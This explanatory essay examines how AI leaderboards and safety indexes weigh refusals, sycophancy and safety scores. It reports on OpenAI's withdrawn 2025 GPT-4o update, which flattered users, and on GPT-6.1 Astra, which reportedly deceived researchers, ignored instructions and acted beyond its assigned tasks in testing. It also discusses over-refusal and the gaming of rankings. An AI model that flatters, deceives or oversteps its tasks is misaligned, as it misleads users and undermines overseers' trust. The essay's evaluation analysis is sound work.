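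Developers can also reduce the penalty without giving dangerous help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but no actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

Models can also win votes in a less welcome way, by answering every prompt. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how people choose between chatbots. It estimates that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often, which lets weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. A model's rank on Arena therefore reflects its developer's refusal policy as well as the quality of its answers.

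AI judges rate ethical refusals more favorably than human voters do. When GPT-4o judged the battles, these refusals won 31% of them. Part of the increase over human voting comes from GPT-4o declaring fewer ties, but the ratio of wins to losses also rose, from 0.16 to 0.62. Replacing human voters with an AI judge would therefore help models that refuse more often. Pasch takes no position on whether human voters or AI judges have the better standard.

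### Flattery and confident errors

People may also vote for answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Arena votes and two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. The researchers, who worked at Meta, had an AI grader score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

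| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, Arena voters only weakly prefer agreement. In 52% of battles, the two answers were equally agreeable. Agreement is also often appropriate, such as when the user is right about a fact. The 23-point margin for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships is more worrying, because a good answer would push back. But that category may contain little more than 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion, and the margin of error could then be about 13 points either way. The more agreeable answers may also have won for other reasons, such as coming from better models.

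The difference between the datasets suggests that the way people vote matters. Arena's voters choose the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. On invalid moral claims, those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. An arena could recruit a similar panel to check its ordinary votes.

Conversation may strengthen people's preference for flattery. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave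 the most useful advice.

Arena's voters also reward confidence. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly they favoured various traits, with positive scores for traits they preferred. Factual correctness scored 0.11 and confident statements 0.10, while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. Containing less harmful information made almost no difference, scoring −0.02.

Voters reward confidence and punish errors, but the scores for separate traits do not show which matters more when an answer is both confident and wrong. The outcome probably depends on whether the voter notices the mistake. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters overlooked factual errors that experts caught. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment outside Arena in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised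 average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91.

Arena's style control corrects for length and formatting, so it would not remove a preference for agreement. AI judges would not solve the problem either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these judges favoured flattering and vague answers more than human annotators did, so an operator who switched to them to protect refusals might end up rewarding flattery.

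Comparing models on strangers' prompts may also miss the conditions that make models most sycophantic. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Assistants that remember their users can draw on such information, but an arena normally compares models without it.

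### What happened when OpenAI trained on approval

A model trained on users' approval can become more flattering than anyone intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Developers train chatbots by rewarding some answers more than others, and this update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy.

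The decision to release the update is just as relevant to leaderboards. Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could support their concern. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to block launches over problems such as deception and sycophancy even when user tests looked good.

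This episode did not involve Arena, but it is evidence about what can happen when a company trains and selects models on users' approval, which arenas also measure. It does not establish whether developers have made their models more flattering to climb Arena's ranking.

### A safety test inside an average

A multi-benchmark aggregate can include a test of safety, but a model may then make up for a bad safety score with good scores elsewhere. Suppose a developer's new version gains 2 points on each of nine capability tests and loses 15 on a safety test. Its mean rises:

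(9 × 2 − 15) / 10 = 0.3

The safety test would need about 12% of the weight, rather than 10%, to keep the mean from rising. A higher weight would only increase the capability gain needed to offset the safety loss. Even if safety had half the weight, a 15-point capability gain would cancel out the loss. An index with no safety test gives safety a weight of zero.

Rules that use ranks have the same problem. The new version beats the old one on nine tests out of ten, so it wins a majority vote among the tests however far its safety score falls. Under the Borda count, a model that drops from first to last among eleven models on the safety test loses ten points, but it can regain them by moving up two places on each of five other tests.

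These results follow from the arithmetic and do not show how often real models become less safe as they improve in capability. A leaderboard's operator can prevent such trades of safety for capability in several ways, but each requires giving up something that voting theorists value.

| Rule | Result for the new version | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Ranks 0.3 points above the old version | Protection against trading safety for capability |
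| Separate columns | Higher on capability, lower on safety | A single overall ranking |
| Minimum standard | Qualifies only if its safety score is still high enough | Equal treatment of the tests |
| Safety veto | Cannot rank above the old version | Majority rule, and sometimes a consistent ranking |

A leaderboard that lists capability and safety in separate columns lets readers decide how to weigh them. If one model is more capable and another is safer, neither comes first overall, so the leaderboard fails Arrow's requirement that the result always be a ranking. Readers who care only about capability can ignore the safety column.

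With a minimum standard, the operator ranks models by capability but excludes any whose safety score is too low. A low coding score can lower a model's rank but cannot exclude it. Differences in safety between models on the same side of the minimum have no effect. If the minimum is 80, a model that falls from 95 to 80 keeps its place, but one that falls from 80 to 79 is excluded.

A fixed minimum safety score, unlike a relative one, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives among the models that qualify. If the operator admitted the safest half of the models, a developer's model could qualify because someone else had entered a few dangerous ones.

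A stricter rule gives the safety test a veto, so that one model ranks above another only if it is more capable and scores at least as high on the safety test. A model with a lower safety score then cannot rank above the other, even if it does better on nine capability tests. The safety test is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because it can block a model but cannot by itself put the model with the highest safety score first.

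The drawback is that some models may have no consistent order. Suppose A scores 80 on both capability and safety, B scores 90 on capability and 60 on safety, and C scores 70 on both. A ranks above C because it scores higher on both counts. B is more capable than either but less safe, so it ties with both. In a proper ranking, A and C would then also tie with each other.

Vetoes are also sensitive to noise. If ten safety tests each have a veto, and an unchanged model has an even chance of scoring slightly lower on each by luck, it will avoid all ten vetoes about one time in a thousand. An operator would have to allow a margin of error, which would let some small declines through.

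### How safety rankings combine their votes

A safety-only leaderboard avoids trading safety against capability, but it still has to combine results for different hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. A group of specialised AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small percentage of the answers. Each chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard.

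The grades for individual hazards matter because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 3% of prompts for each of twelve hazards. Another gives them to 1% of prompts for eleven of the hazards but 25% for the twelfth. Both average 3%, but nobody should use the second chatbot where the twelfth hazard is likely to arise.

AILuminate's grading also involves a reference system. Unlike a mean win rate, a grade measured against a fixed reference would not change when another chatbot is added, but it could change if the operator replaced the reference. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts hidden and publishes others for practice.

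AILuminate v1.0 checks for answers that break the rules, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would do well. Arena has the opposite fault, because its voters penalise even justified refusals. A fair comparison needs both dangerous requests, which a good model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer. AILuminate v1.0 also covers only US English and single exchanges, so it cannot detect harm that develops over a long conversation.

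The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ranks companies instead of models in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their assessments.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
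|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Here too, averaging lets companies offset low grades in some domains with high grades in others. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI, but a B+ for sharing information. The institute publishes the domain grades, so readers can see these differences.

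Some ranks depend on very small differences. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points. Assuming all seven experts and all six domains count equally, Alibaba Cloud would move ahead if one expert raised one of its grades from D- to D+, which would add about 0.014 points.

The institute says its experts apply absolute standards, so adding a tenth company should leave the other grades unchanged. But people who grade nine companies together may compare them with each other. Outsiders cannot easily check for this because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

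Companies can also influence the evidence. The institute sends them a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Five companies answered, and they hold the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. This incentive is useful if it improves disclosure, but a company could also raise its grade by describing its safety work better without doing more of it. The institute warns that companies' public commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

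A red-teaming arena, where people compete to make models break their rules, would test behaviour more directly, but its results would depend on the attackers. A model attacked by experts could look less safe than one attacked by beginners, so the operator would need to estimate the attackers' skill as well as the models' resistance, much as Epoch estimates the difficulty of tests. Arena's own Alignment Index tracks AI agents' failures instead of asking users whether they liked a refusal.

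### When a safety score mostly tracks capability

Safety benchmarks may add less independent information than their names suggest. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' safety benchmark scores with their general capability and the computing power used to train them, and found that many of the scores correlated highly with capability. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, capability would account for 81% of the variation in a safety score.

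Such a test can still measure something useful. A more capable model may make fewer factual errors, which benefits users. But a developer that cites the higher score as progress in safety research may be taking credit for an improvement that would have come with a larger model anyway. The paper calls this safetywashing. It also points out that a low correlation does not make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

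A safety test whose scores closely track capability acts almost like another capability test when it is combined with others in an index. Adding several such tests would make the index appear to give safety more weight without much changing how it ranks models. The tests that matter most for safety are those on which a more capable model can do worse. Sycophancy tests may be among them, because an OpenAI update that made its model flatter users looked good on most of the company's own evaluations.

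### Ranks and fixed standards

Every ranking has a first place, even if all the models in it are dangerous. The top company in the AI Safety Index has a C+, and no company has more than a D+ for existential safety. Ranks can also hide a general decline. Of the eight companies that had a grade in the previous edition, four now have a lower grade and one has a higher grade. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, which its second-place rank does not show.

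Arena scores have the same limitation. They show only the differences between models, so no score means "safe enough", and every score could stay the same even if all the models became worse by the same amount. High ranks also attract users whether or not a model deserves its place. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) that someone could game a ranking to spread a tampered model.

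To judge whether a model is safe enough, a developer needs to know how often it fails, how much harm each failure does and how many people will use it. If an AI agent takes an unauthorised action in one task out of 1,000 and carries out 10 million tasks a day, it takes 10,000 unauthorised actions a day, even if every rival takes them more often.

Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For the absence of failures to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires

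n ≈ 3 / p

A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. Ranking two models by failure rate may take far fewer trials if both fail often, but the ranking does not establish that either is acceptable.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of the company's own safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how rival models would have done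 on the same tests.

The case also shows that safety does not always rise with capability. Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so a capability ranking might have put it near the top. One model does not overturn the general correlation reported in *Safetywashing*, but a separate safety standard exists to catch such exceptions.

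The decision also contrasts with OpenAI's in April 2025, when positive reactions from users outweighed its testers' doubts. It fits the company's later promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, though that promise may not have decided the matter.

The value of a fixed standard depends on the tests behind it and the people who enforce it. OpenAI set its own standard and judged its own model against it. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

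Competition can also weaken such standards. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company with a conditional promise could continue past a level at which it had once promised to pause, because a rival had not paused.
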